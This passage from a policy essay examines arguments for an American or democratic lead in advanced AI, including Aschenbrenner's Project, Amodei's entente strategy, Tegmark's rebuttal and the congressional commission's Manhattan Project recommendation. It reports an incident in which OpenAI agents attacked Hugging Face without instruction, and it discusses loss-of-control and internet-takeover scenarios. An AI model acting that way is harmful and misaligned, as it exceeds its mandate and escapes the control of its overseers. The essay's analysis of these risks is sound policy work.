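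Ten cases can't prove much, particularly as rivalry may cause states both to talk about national security and to fail to cooperate. But the critic's more specific point about the healthy lead is hard to answer. To build the lead, the government has to be persuaded that falling behind would be fatal, but to use it, the same government has to be persuaded that it can safely slow down. The critic cites the "missile gap", when Americans in the late 1950s feared a Soviet missile advantage that did not exist, and the Manhattan Project, which continued after the German bomb programme it was meant to beat had failed. In both cases the United States was well ahead but did not act like it. Aschenbrenner's two-year lead would not help safety if officials thought it was two months, or if they knew it was two years and still refused to give up six months of it.

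The critic also thought that the essay's influence depended on how the AI safety community received it, and noted that an article in The Economist about "situational awareness" had not mentioned Aschenbrenner by name.

### Is a Manhattan Project for AI inevitable?

Even if AI becomes essential to military power, the government may not run it. Electricity, steel, jet engines and computers are also essential, and armies that lacked them lost to armies that had them. The American government bought what it needed from private industry instead of gathering all the engineers into a secret project of its own. It kept secret only the last few stages, such as the design of a particular bomber. Nuclear weapons are the exception, since the state controls almost everything from the enriched uranium onwards.

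The argument then depends on whether superintelligence would be more like a bomb or more like electricity. It would be like electricity if companies sold general-purpose intelligence that each customer had to combine with its own data, tools and procedures. The armed forces could then keep their applications secret and leave the rest of the industry alone. The strongest argument for Aschenbrenner's view is that model weights can be stolen. Unlike a power grid, an automated researcher can be stolen almost whole by copying its weights. A training cluster costing $100 billion or more is also a bottleneck that a government could control, like a uranium enrichment plant. This is a good reason to expect the government to become much more involved in security, but a weaker reason to expect the laboratories to merge under a single command, because the state can impose guards, vetting and secrecy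 on private firms, as it already does with defence contractors.

By May 2026, events had gone against Aschenbrenner's political forecast. Dubach found no merger of the laboratories, no trillions from Congress and no coordinated coalition of democracies, and the government had not used its emergency production powers for a superintelligence project. Export controls on chips had loosened. Aschenbrenner had expected advances in the technology to drive political change, and the technology had largely advanced on his schedule. However, he expected the government to act by 2027 or 2028, so he could still be right.

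## Why did the heads of AI companies call for a lead by democracies?

In July 2024, a month after Aschenbrenner published his essays, Sam Altman made a much shorter case for an American lead. Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which had fired Aschenbrenner. His *Washington Post* article, *Who will control the future of AI?* (Altman, 2024), described two possible worlds. In one, the United States and its allies advance a global AI and spread its benefits. In the other, countries or movements with different values use AI to "cement and expand their power". Altman wrote that there was "no third option".

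Altman wanted the United States to lead a global coalition. It would need better security, more physical infrastructure, a coherent trade policy for AI and new ways of agreeing on global norms, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future*. He asked for a technological lead, which is much less than a decisive military advantage. He didn't say how large the lead should be or claim that it would let anyone defeat China.

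Dario Amodei went further that October. He runs Anthropic, which he co-founded after working at OpenAI, now one of its main rivals. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about what could go right, such as cures for diseases and faster economic growth, but its section on peace and governance contains a military strategy. He had in mind a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "powerful AI" or a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and it lies somewhere between AGI and superintelligence.

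### How the coalition would win

Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei feared that AI would free dictators from depending on people who might refuse an order. He wanted democracies to be ahead when powerful AI arrived, and he called his plan for this the "entente" strategy.

The coalition would secure the supply chain for AI and keep chips and chip-making machines away from its adversaries. A group of countries can do this better than any one of them, because American firms design the leading chips but Taiwan makes most of them, using machines from the Netherlands and Japan. The members would quickly build larger models and data centres while their rivals were short of chips, and use the resulting AI to gain "robust military superiority". At the same time, they would offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported the coalition. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated,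 until even the coalition's worst adversaries would do better to accept the offer than to compete with a stronger enemy.

Aschenbrenner proposed offering a similar bargain, but only once the United States was clearly going to win. Amodei's coalition would start sharing earlier, so undecided countries would have some evidence of whether it kept its word. An adversary would still have to trust the coalition to keep sharing after the adversary had given up competing.

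Amodei hoped that even a temporary lead might become a lasting one and produce an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, leaving the United States and its allies without a serious rival, and many people in the West expected liberal democracy to spread almost everywhere. That period ended, but in Amodei's version AI would keep the democracies dominant.

It is hard to say how much power this requires. In 1991 Moscow still had many thousands of nuclear warheads, so the United States could not have conquered Russia without unacceptable losses. It had neither a decisive military advantage nor anything like world domination in Bostrom's sense. If Amodei wanted only what the West had in 1991, he was asking for less than Aschenbrenner. But the Soviet Union collapsed largely because of internal problems. A coalition would probably need something much closer to a decisive strategic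 advantage to keep unwilling rivals subordinate forever.

### One side with powerful AI, or two

On 6 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* in The Wall Street Journal. They told the incoming administration that it could establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world", and asked for strong export controls. Later that month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent, and people began asking whether the controls had failed.

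Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's costs were roughly on trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. He also estimated that DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, was weaker than the best American models, by enough to halve the expected training cost. Together, these estimates meant it would have been normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much to train as an American model from the year before. He did not expect cheaper training to reduce demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on training better models.

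He thought that AI smarter than almost all people at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips. He expected American companies to have those chips, and said the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI on both sides, if China had them too. Otherwise only the United States and its allies would have such models, making the world "unipolar", at least for a while. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion. He argued that a country can hide purchases on that scale but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion.

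Amodei did not expect the bipolar world to stay balanced. China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses, and it had a large industrial base, so even if it were only equal in AI, it might end up ahead in everything. In the unipolar world, the leading democracies could use their AI to build better AI and so turn "a temporary lead" into "a durable advantage". Bostrom made the same argument about a fast takeoff, but with a single project in the lead instead of a group of democracies. In a footnote, Amodei said that he wanted China to have AI's benefits in science and medicine, and that the goal was to stop authoritarian countries from "gaining military dominance". That aim is defensive, but the footnote would do little to reassure a Chinese official, because the world Amodei preferred would give dominance to the democracies.

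His emphasis on chips partly addresses Aschenbrenner's worry about spies. A country that steals a model's weights gets an equally capable model, but it still needs chips to run millions of copies.

404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objected that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one "aren't really the only choices". Many outcomes between Amodei's two worlds are also possible. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, the best Chinese models trail American ones by several months or more, and Chinese laboratories are short of chips and capital. If that gap persists, China will have its own powerful AI somewhat later than the United States and will run fewer copies of it.

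### Who would hold the lead, and who could restrain them?

Aschenbrenner wanted one project under the American government, with close allies attached to it. In Amodei's coalition, each country would run its own affairs and AI companies would remain privately owned. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), his fullest description of the coalition, he proposed that members share chips freely, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another with AI and renounce AI-powered repression. Less democratic countries could join later if they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would join.

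In principle, many governments would hold the advantage, but the strongest models belong to American companies that have to obey American law. Allies that can lose access in an afternoon do not have much of a lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that one Friday afternoon in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define.

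The two plans also differ in how long the lead should last. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead large enough that the United States could give up some of it to work on safety, although his final deal with China would have made the American victory permanent. Amodei hoped from the start that the lead might last.

Allies could restrain the leading country in a way that Aschenbrenner's chain of command could not, if they had something it needed. The Netherlands, for example, could withhold its lithography machines. This check would weaken if the leading country's AI could design replacements.

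Amodei gave much more attention to restraint in 2026. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranked those he feared might use AI to seize power: the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, then AI companies. He admitted that including AI companies was awkward for the head of one. He wrote that the world needs democracies armed with AI to fight autocracies but that, like an immune system, they could turn on the people they protect. He ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether, and he worried that too few people might control an army of drones. In June he added a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home and a requirement that courts and legislatures oversee such weapons.

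Anthropic had set its own limits when it took military work. According to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai, it barred the Pentagon from using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Most of these limits protect people in democracies from their own governments. For everyone else, Amodei proposed an international taboo on the worst abuses, including certain offensive uses of autonomous weapons. But if the strategy worked, nobody outside the coalition would be strong enough to hold it to the taboo.

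### Tegmark's reply

Max Tegmark answered Amodei the same month in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 call for a six-month pause. He argued that, regardless of one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, the strategy was "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests".

Tegmark argued that a race to build uncontrollable AI, unlike an ordinary arms race, has no winner, because the AI itself ends up with the advantage whichever side finishes first. The coalition can gain military superiority from its country of geniuses only if the geniuses do what it wants. He thinks companies are much closer to building such systems than to controlling them, and racing leaves less time to learn how to control them. Ten years earlier, Bostrom had also worried that the AI itself might end up with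 the advantage.

Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, brought the argument to Congress in June 2025, when he told a House committee that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". He still wanted the United States to beat China commercially and militarily, but he was open to a narrow dialogue with Beijing on superintelligence, and perhaps a deal if both sides could verify it. His position shows that a China hawk can accept Tegmark's argument.

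Amodei's main answer is that losing control is a risk but far from certain. In January 2026 he wrote that people who call disaster inevitable usually mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. The argument assumes that an AI system pursues one goal single-mindedly, but researchers at Anthropic find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He took seriously the possibility that some models might still behave destructively. He also argued that if democracies hold back, authoritarian states will get powerful AI first. This second argument is weaker against Tegmark, who expects the authoritarian state to lose control as well.

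Whether the coalition should rush depends on the value and probability assigned to each outcome. Suppose that someone rates a future under democratic control at 100, a future under the Chinese Communist Party at 30, and a future in which people lose control of AI at zero. If the coalition is careful, it has a 60 per cent chance of finishing first, and there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control whoever wins. The expected score is 0.9 × (60 + 12), or about 65. Now suppose that rushing raises the coalition's chance of finishing first to 80 per cent. If rushing also raises the chance of losing control to 20 per cent, the score rises to about 69, so rushing is better. If it raises that chance to 30 per cent, the score falls to about 60. I made up these inputs, and small changes to them reverse the answer. If loss of control were certain, building the AI would score zero no matter who finished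 first.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, raised a related problem after Amodei's essay of September 2026. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asked how a small advantage in models becomes military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He also asked why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant. This second question becomes harder to answer the more military value Amodei claims for a lead. In June Amodei had compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War, a gap of at least 450 years. For three years to be worth that much, military technology would have to advance about 150 times faster than it did over those centuries, whereas Aschenbrenner had assumed a little over ten times the normal pace.

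### The companies' own interest

Both chief executives stood to gain if Washington agreed with them. Export controls hold back Chinese competitors, and government support for infrastructure would help OpenAI grow. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* noted a "general undertone" in Altman's article that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. The Center for AI Policy, a group campaigning for safety laws, published *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* on the day the article appeared. The group's director agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but said that these measures were not enough. By October the group was harsher, and its *Sam Altman’s Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) complained that Altman's agenda had focused on getting government money and contained no concrete safety proposals.

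Amodei's proposed coalition would also suit the companies better than Aschenbrenner's national project, because they would stay in business and could sell to a growing group of countries.

It is also easier for a company to recommend a slowdown when it is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a scholar of political communication, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026. He added that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

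The heads of AI companies have money at stake but can still be right, and chipmakers who want to sell to China have an equally strong interest in the opposite conclusion. The AI companies' interests are a good reason to be careful with claims that outsiders cannot check, such as how much AI is speeding up research inside a laboratory, but they are very little evidence of whether a unipolar world would be safer.

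Anthropic has also given up some business for its position. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies majority-owned from restricted regions such as China, wherever those companies were based. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that no other frontier AI company had done this. In June 2026 Amodei asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe models, including his own company's. This suggests that he wanted more than to avoid government interference, although a rich company with a large safety staff might cope with such a law better than its smaller rivals.

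### What Amodei kept and changed in 2026

*The Adolescence of Technology* appeared on 26 January 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026). In it, Amodei largely kept his earlier strategy. He thought that refusing to sell chips to China might be the most important measure, and that a coalition with "predominance in powerful AI" could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. He also came closer than before to claiming that AI could give a country a decisive military advantage. He doubted that nuclear deterrence would hold against an AI "country of geniuses", which might find submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. He conceded that this might prove impossible, but thought the stakes too high to count on that. He was warning about what China might do with such an advantage, but if he is right, the coalition could do the same.

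Amodei was still pressing for a lead in July 2026. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that he called that month for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on chips and distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

Scaling quickly had been part of the 2024 strategy, but in September Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer. His second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

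He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and he committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law prevented this. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". This was a cautious shift from January, when he had described himself as a sceptic about most international cooperation on AI, with biological weapons as a possible exception.

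He still wanted the United States to keep its lead. He wanted to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China and to prevent the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He said that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice this lead.

That promise is hard to reconcile with the size of the lead. Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two" for safety work. If Chinese models trail by several months, as Brookings reports, the United States cannot slow down by a year and stay ahead unless chip controls widen the gap or China slows down too. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei accepts that the lead limits how much democracies can slow down. Aschenbrenner had raised the same problem in 2024 with his example of a two-month lead.

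Neither government welcomed the plan. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of AI governance. Falcucci, a policy adviser, made a milder complaint in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to Singapore's *Straits Times*. Falcucci thought the case for export controls might well be sound, but considered it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate.

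## How did a "Manhattan Project" for AI become a recommendation to Congress?

Altman and Amodei wanted private companies to build advanced AI with the government's help. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge, in what he called The Project, but he presented this mostly as a forecast. On 19 November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China put a similar idea first on its list of recommendations, calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A prominent call for a Manhattan Project in AI eighteen months earlier had aimed to make the technology safe.

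### From safety to acquisition

The Manhattan Project's name has become shorthand for any large, urgent government research effort, so people who use it can mean quite different things.

In May 2023, Politico published *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* by Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He wanted the government to bring together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to share their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules and stop racing each other. The government would also build highly secure data centres with no internet connection. Companies would have to train and test their riskiest models there, and work together on alignment research.

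Hammond's proposal borrowed the wartime project's scale and tight security, but not its race against a rival country. The atomic bomb was valuable to the United States partly because no other country had one. A reliable way of controlling AI systems would still be valuable to Americans if China had it too, and probably more so. A safety project would therefore have good reason to guard its models while publishing much of its research.

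In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that allies of Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, had drafted an executive order on AI. It would have started a series of "Manhattan Projects" for military technology and ordered a review of regulations the drafters thought burdensome. The Post linked the draft to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank run by former Trump officials. The institute said the draft was not its official position. Safety had become a secondary concern, addressed through industry-led agencies that would evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries.

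The commission's version that November had a single object, AGI itself.

| Proposal | What the project would produce | Who would do the work | Provision for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond, May 2023 | Safer AI and knowledge of how to control it | Leading companies, partly in government data centres | The whole purpose |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Superintelligence | One project under the American government | A lead long enough to spend part of it on safety |
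| Trump allies' draft, July 2024 | Military technology | A series of projects | Industry-led agencies to evaluate models |
| The commission, November 2024 | AGI | Companies under government contract | None in the recommendation |

### Who was asking, and for what?

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000, the same month the United States made normal trade relations with China permanent. The commission reports on how that trade affects national security. The leaders of both parties in the House and the Senate choose its 12 members. The commission holds hearings, receives briefings and publishes an annual report, but it cannot fund programmes, write regulations or pass laws. Its recommendations have an effect only if someone in Congress or the administration takes them up.

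In USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the commissioners made 32 recommendations and marked ten as the most important. The first asked Congress to "establish and fund" the new programme, which would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. They named two specific actions:

- Congress should give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies "and others". The pace and scale should be "consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership".
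- Congress should direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", so that the project would have national priority.

Congress usually provides money one year at a time, but a data centre takes years to build and pay for. Multiyear contracts would make companies more likely to build one, because the government would already have agreed to be a customer for several years.

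The DX rating is part of a system that gives defence orders priority. When the government rates an order, an American supplier generally has to accept it and fill it before unrated orders. DX orders also go ahead of those with the lower rating, DO. Officials reserve DX for a few programmes, such as the submarine-launched Trident nuclear missiles. Suppose a factory can make 100 large electrical transformers a year and has already sold them all. If the AGI programme places a DX order for 40, the factory must supply those first, and 40 transformers promised to other customers arrive late.

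A rating moves existing supplies around and does not create more, so hospitals, utilities and other buyers of the same equipment would wait longer. The rating would help most with equipment that American factories make too slowly, such as transformers. It would help less with advanced chips, because the law does not bind the factories in Taiwan that make most of them. It could still affect how an American company like Nvidia divides the chips it receives among its customers. If every leading AI company joined the programme, the rating would give none of them priority over the others.

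The recommendation named no budget, deadline or lead agency. It did not settle who would own the finished system, who could use it, or who would decide whether it was safe to run. Much of Aschenbrenner's case for The Project was about these questions.

Its goal was also muddled. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The journalist Garrison Lovely, who published a critique on the day of the report, pointed out that these are different things: a system as good as people would satisfy the first half of the definition, but the second half is close to superintelligence. The Manhattan Project's scientists could tell they had succeeded when their test bomb exploded in July 1945, but managers of an AGI programme could satisfy half of their definition and still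 have years of work to do on the other half, or no idea how to do it.

### How much evidence was behind it?

All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. The vote shows bipartisan support for the document as a whole, but it is weaker evidence that each commissioner had thought hard about AGI, because the report covered topics from Taiwan to unsafe consumer goods. The second recommendation on the same list was to end the customs exemption for online purchases worth less than $800. The government ended that exemption for Chinese parcels in May 2025, though many others had wanted this too.

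The commissioners held six public hearings that year, none with AGI in its title, and took testimony from 59 expert witnesses. One hearing was about current and emerging technologies, and the others were about consumer products, Chinese military capabilities, the Middle East, trade strategy and stockpiling.

The commissioners make their general argument for a race in the report's technology chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). According to them, a country that secures a lead in key technologies, especially those with first-mover advantages, "will tip the balance of power in its favor". This claim covers several technologies, and it is much weaker than a claim that the leading country could dominate the world or even defeat a nuclear-armed rival. In their summary of the chapter, the commissioners used the phrase "a decisive edge on the battlefield" about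 quantum technology, which uses the behaviour of very small particles to compute, communicate and sense.

The commissioners' findings on AI were fairly encouraging for the United States. It led in AI models and total computing power, and together with like-minded countries it had an advantage in advanced chips. Each side had some advantages in data. China was investing heavily and had found ways around some export controls, but it was having "mixed success". The commissioners worried that Chinese users could rent advanced computing power in data centres outside China. These findings could support the case for staying ahead, which the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had already made in 2021. They don't show that China was trying to build AGI, or that the United States needed a crash programme to build it first.

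Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was critical to take this extremely seriously. He also argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power.

Lovely searched the 793-page report for support for Helberg's claim and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He asked Helberg for comment but had received no reply when he published. He also found elementary mistakes. The report mentioned a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". These mistakes suggest that nobody who knew the subject well had checked the text, though they don't prove the recommendation wrong.

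Lovely then looked at China's public statements. Its 2017 AI plan aimed for world leadership by 2030, a goal that American officials often quote, but the plan's target for the size of the AI industry was 1 trillion yuan, which Lovely put at about $190 billion in today's money. A commercial forecast he cited already expected the AI market in 2030 to reach $155 billion in China and $224 billion in the United States. China's target therefore looked like ambitious industrial policy, since a government that expected AGI to transform its whole economy would presumably have aimed higher. Lovely also quoted Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, who thought a Chinese document of July 2024 was the clearest sign so far that worries about AI safety had reached the top of the Communist Party.

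This argument also has gaps. A plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, after ChatGPT had changed most people's expectations, and a government with a secret AGI programme would not announce it. The commissioners had also received classified briefings and could put what they learned in a classified annex, so they may have had evidence that does not appear in the public report.

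At least one Chinese company was trying to build AGI, and it was good at its work. DeepSeek's founder had said openly that AGI was the company's goal, and the day after the report came out, DeepSeek released a preview of R1, the reasoning model that later shook American markets. But Helberg's statement would lead most readers to imagine a national effort directed from Beijing, and he offered no evidence of one that outsiders could check. Lovely, too, was reminded of the missile gap, when the Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles while the United States had dozens.

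### The commissioners' own case

Commissioner Michael Kuiken, a former national security adviser to Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, had proposed the idea to his colleagues. In early 2025, he explained the thinking behind it to Axios with Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, who had been a Pentagon official in Trump's first term.

Kuiken said that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. He expected the government to work through contracts with AI companies, but said that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He argued that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also been carried out through contracts with industry.

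Kuiken was right that companies did much of the work in the 1940s. DuPont built the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State. But the Army ran the programme, the government owned the plants, and General Leslie Groves could decide what each contractor built and who was allowed to know about it. Kuiken's programme had contracts but no one with Groves's authority, which made it closer to a very large purchasing plan than to the Manhattan Project or Aschenbrenner's version of it.

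Kuiken's argument about whether China was really racing did not depend on secret evidence. He had told the other commissioners to assume that they might be surprised at any time by how advanced China was, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them that it was further ahead than they thought. DeepSeek's success soon afterwards made this advice sound sensible.

The argument that China might surprise the United States supports a race whether China appears to be ahead or behind, since an apparent lag could mean that China is hiding its progress. Policymakers deciding how much to spend on precautions need to estimate how likely a surprise is and what the precautions would cost. Better intelligence on Chinese laboratories and better protection for American ones would also reduce the danger of a surprise, without requiring anyone to build AGI sooner.

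At worst, racing could lead to loss of control. When Axios asked about this, Kuiken answered that he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". He agreed that there were risks and that "we're gonna have to confront those issues". His preference for American democracy addresses who should have AGI if people can control it. Tegmark had objected a few months earlier that people might not be able to control it, in which case it would matter much less who had built it.

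Schriver did not think the new administration was "completely allergic to regulations". He was more worried that the United States would be complacent while China surged ahead.

### Planning a project that China could not steal

*America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025, examines how the government could run such a programme. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security, spent a year on the report and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, researchers and executives at leading AI companies, data centre builders and constitutional lawyers. They also toured data centres with former special forces soldiers to see how an attacker might get in.

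They made much bolder claims than the commissioners about what the winner would gain. They wrote that superintelligence would bring "a decisive, and possibly permanent strategic advantage" to whoever first built and controlled it. This is nearly Bostrom's term, now applied to a technology that they said "must be built by, secured in, and controlled from America".

But the Harrises thought the United States was in no position to win the race yet: "Until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose." National security professionals described to them how a race could go wrong. An American company gets noticeably close to superintelligence, and Chinese spies copy what they need to reproduce the work. The spies then quietly sabotage the company's efforts while Chinese companies complete the work. If this is realistic, contracts and priority ratings that sped up American laboratories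 would also speed up China's progress unless better security came first.

How realistic it is depends on how badly Chinese intelligence has penetrated the companies. The Harrises thought it had almost certainly penetrated all the leading ones. Much of their evidence comes from unnamed insiders, and they blacked out some passages. One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies were probably copying everything. The public cases they cite, such as a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, show that theft happens, but not that every laboratory has been compromised.

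A former OpenAI researcher told the Harrises that the company fully understood the danger. He guessed that it didn't care, because better security would slow it down in the race, while the government would impose a light penalty at most for bad security. If he was right, government contracts could help, since a large customer can refuse to pay until security measures are in place. The commission did not attach that condition to its contracts.

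Securing a project would also conflict with doing it quickly. The Harrises expected that moving the production of Chinese components and Taiwanese chips to the United States would take years. But many people in the industry told them that AI able to automate most software engineering was less than a year away. The Harrises concluded that the government might have to start building a new, fully secure data centre within months. It would use about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

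Another difficulty was that a large fraction of researchers at the leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and the Harrises feared that Beijing could pressure those with relatives in China. The original Manhattan Project shows how hard this is to resolve. It depended on refugees and immigrants from enemy countries, such as Enrico Fermi from Italy and Hans Bethe from Germany. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, but so did Theodore Hall, who was born in New York. Excluding foreigners would have deprived the project of some of its best scientists without keeping Hall out.

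Unlike the commissioners, the Harrises made loss of control a central problem. They wanted a national project to produce "denial capabilities", whose details they blacked out, but said these would be useless if the AI behaved unpredictably. They acknowledged in a footnote that people might be unable to meaningfully control superintelligence, and said this should be "a huge factor" in national strategy. They also wanted safeguards like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the system unchecked, and a plan for eventually sharing the benefits with ordinary Americans.

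The Harrises still treated speed as imperative, because "the race to superintelligence is already on". Their main evidence of a Chinese national effort was infrastructure spending of about a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for lower Chinese prices, which they said "could be viewed as" a first move towards a coordinated strategy. But China could also have been building data centres for ordinary uses, as the United States was doing on a larger scale. The Harrises explained more fully than Helberg how a race might unfold, but they did not have much better public evidence that Beijing had entered one.

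### What became of the recommendation

Congress was busy with a budget bill when Kuiken and Schriver spoke to Axios, and did not create the programme they wanted. But the Trump administration adopted the Manhattan Project comparison for its Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science.

The commissioners soon turned to other subjects. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), published on 18 November 2025, has chapters on supply chains, electricity and a second "China shock" to world trade. The technology initiative that made news was for quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The commissioners wrote that whoever leads in quantum technology "will control the encryption of the digital economy" and make breakthroughs in materials, energy and medicine. They mentioned AI in brackets after the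 word "quantum".

The argument had barely changed since 2024: Congress should pay for the country to master an important technology first, because the first country to do so will gain a lasting advantage. The claim about encryption is easier to examine than most claims about AGI. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today, but American standards for quantum-resistant encryption had existed since August 2024. The first country to build such a computer would gain less if more organisations had already switched to the new standards.

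In March 2026 the commission published a paper by a research working group. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a list of key concepts, but it is about a different kind of advantage, which China could gain through its industry. Chinese companies release open models, which anyone can download and run. Factories use them and produce data about real industrial processes, which developers can use to build better industrial AI. Open models also reduce the computing power a factory needs, so China can keep collecting the data without the most advanced chips. The working group concluded that even successful controls on the chips used for training "may not prevent China from building AI advantages rooted in its physical economy".

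This is closer to Lovely's account of China than to Helberg's. Researchers outside the government were reaching similar conclusions. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", partly because of official priorities and partly because of constraints on their industry. A chip shortage could explain some of this, so Beijing might pursue AGI if it had enough chips. But if China's main advantage comes from its factories, an American programme to reach AGI first would do little to counter it, unless AGI were powerful enough to make factories a minor concern.

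The commission published USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November 2026. The report had a chapter on Chinese efforts to control every layer of AI technology, "from Wafer to Weights", and made 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), mentions no programme to acquire AGI among them. Schriver and Kuiken, who had defended the AGI programme, were by then the commission's chair and vice chair, so their departure cannot explain the change of emphasis.

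The AI proposals in that summary aim to protect what the United States already has. The commissioners wanted to require independent security reviews and time-limited permits for some uses of Chinese open models, such as running critical infrastructure or handling sensitive personal data. They also wanted companies that sell advanced AI chips to China to prove that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity Americans needed, including advanced memory and packaging. The 2026 proposal would stop Chinese customers from getting ahead of American AI projects for scarce equipment. This is a much smaller intervention than the DX rating, which would have put those projects first in line.

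The commissioners still saw computing power as the main American advantage. They found that the gap remained significant, mainly because of export controls, and that the Chinese military was seeking Nvidia's best chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Chinese companies had also been using such chips remotely, through data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. The commissioners had warned about this remote access in 2024, in the same report that asked for a Manhattan Project, and the Commerce Department had only just issued a rule to stop it.

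## Could a lead in AI be decisive against a nuclear-armed state?

The proposals described so far are all based on the premise that the first country to have very advanced AI would gain great power over the others. The congressional commissioners expected the balance of power to tip, while Aschenbrenner expected "complete dominance", even over countries with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner's claim would provide the strongest justification for a crash programme, but it is also the hardest to establish.

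Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, identify two conditions that superintelligence would have to meet to give its first developer a decisive military advantage:

1. It must make military capability jump very quickly. If capability rose gradually, other states could build their own superintelligence and stay roughly level.
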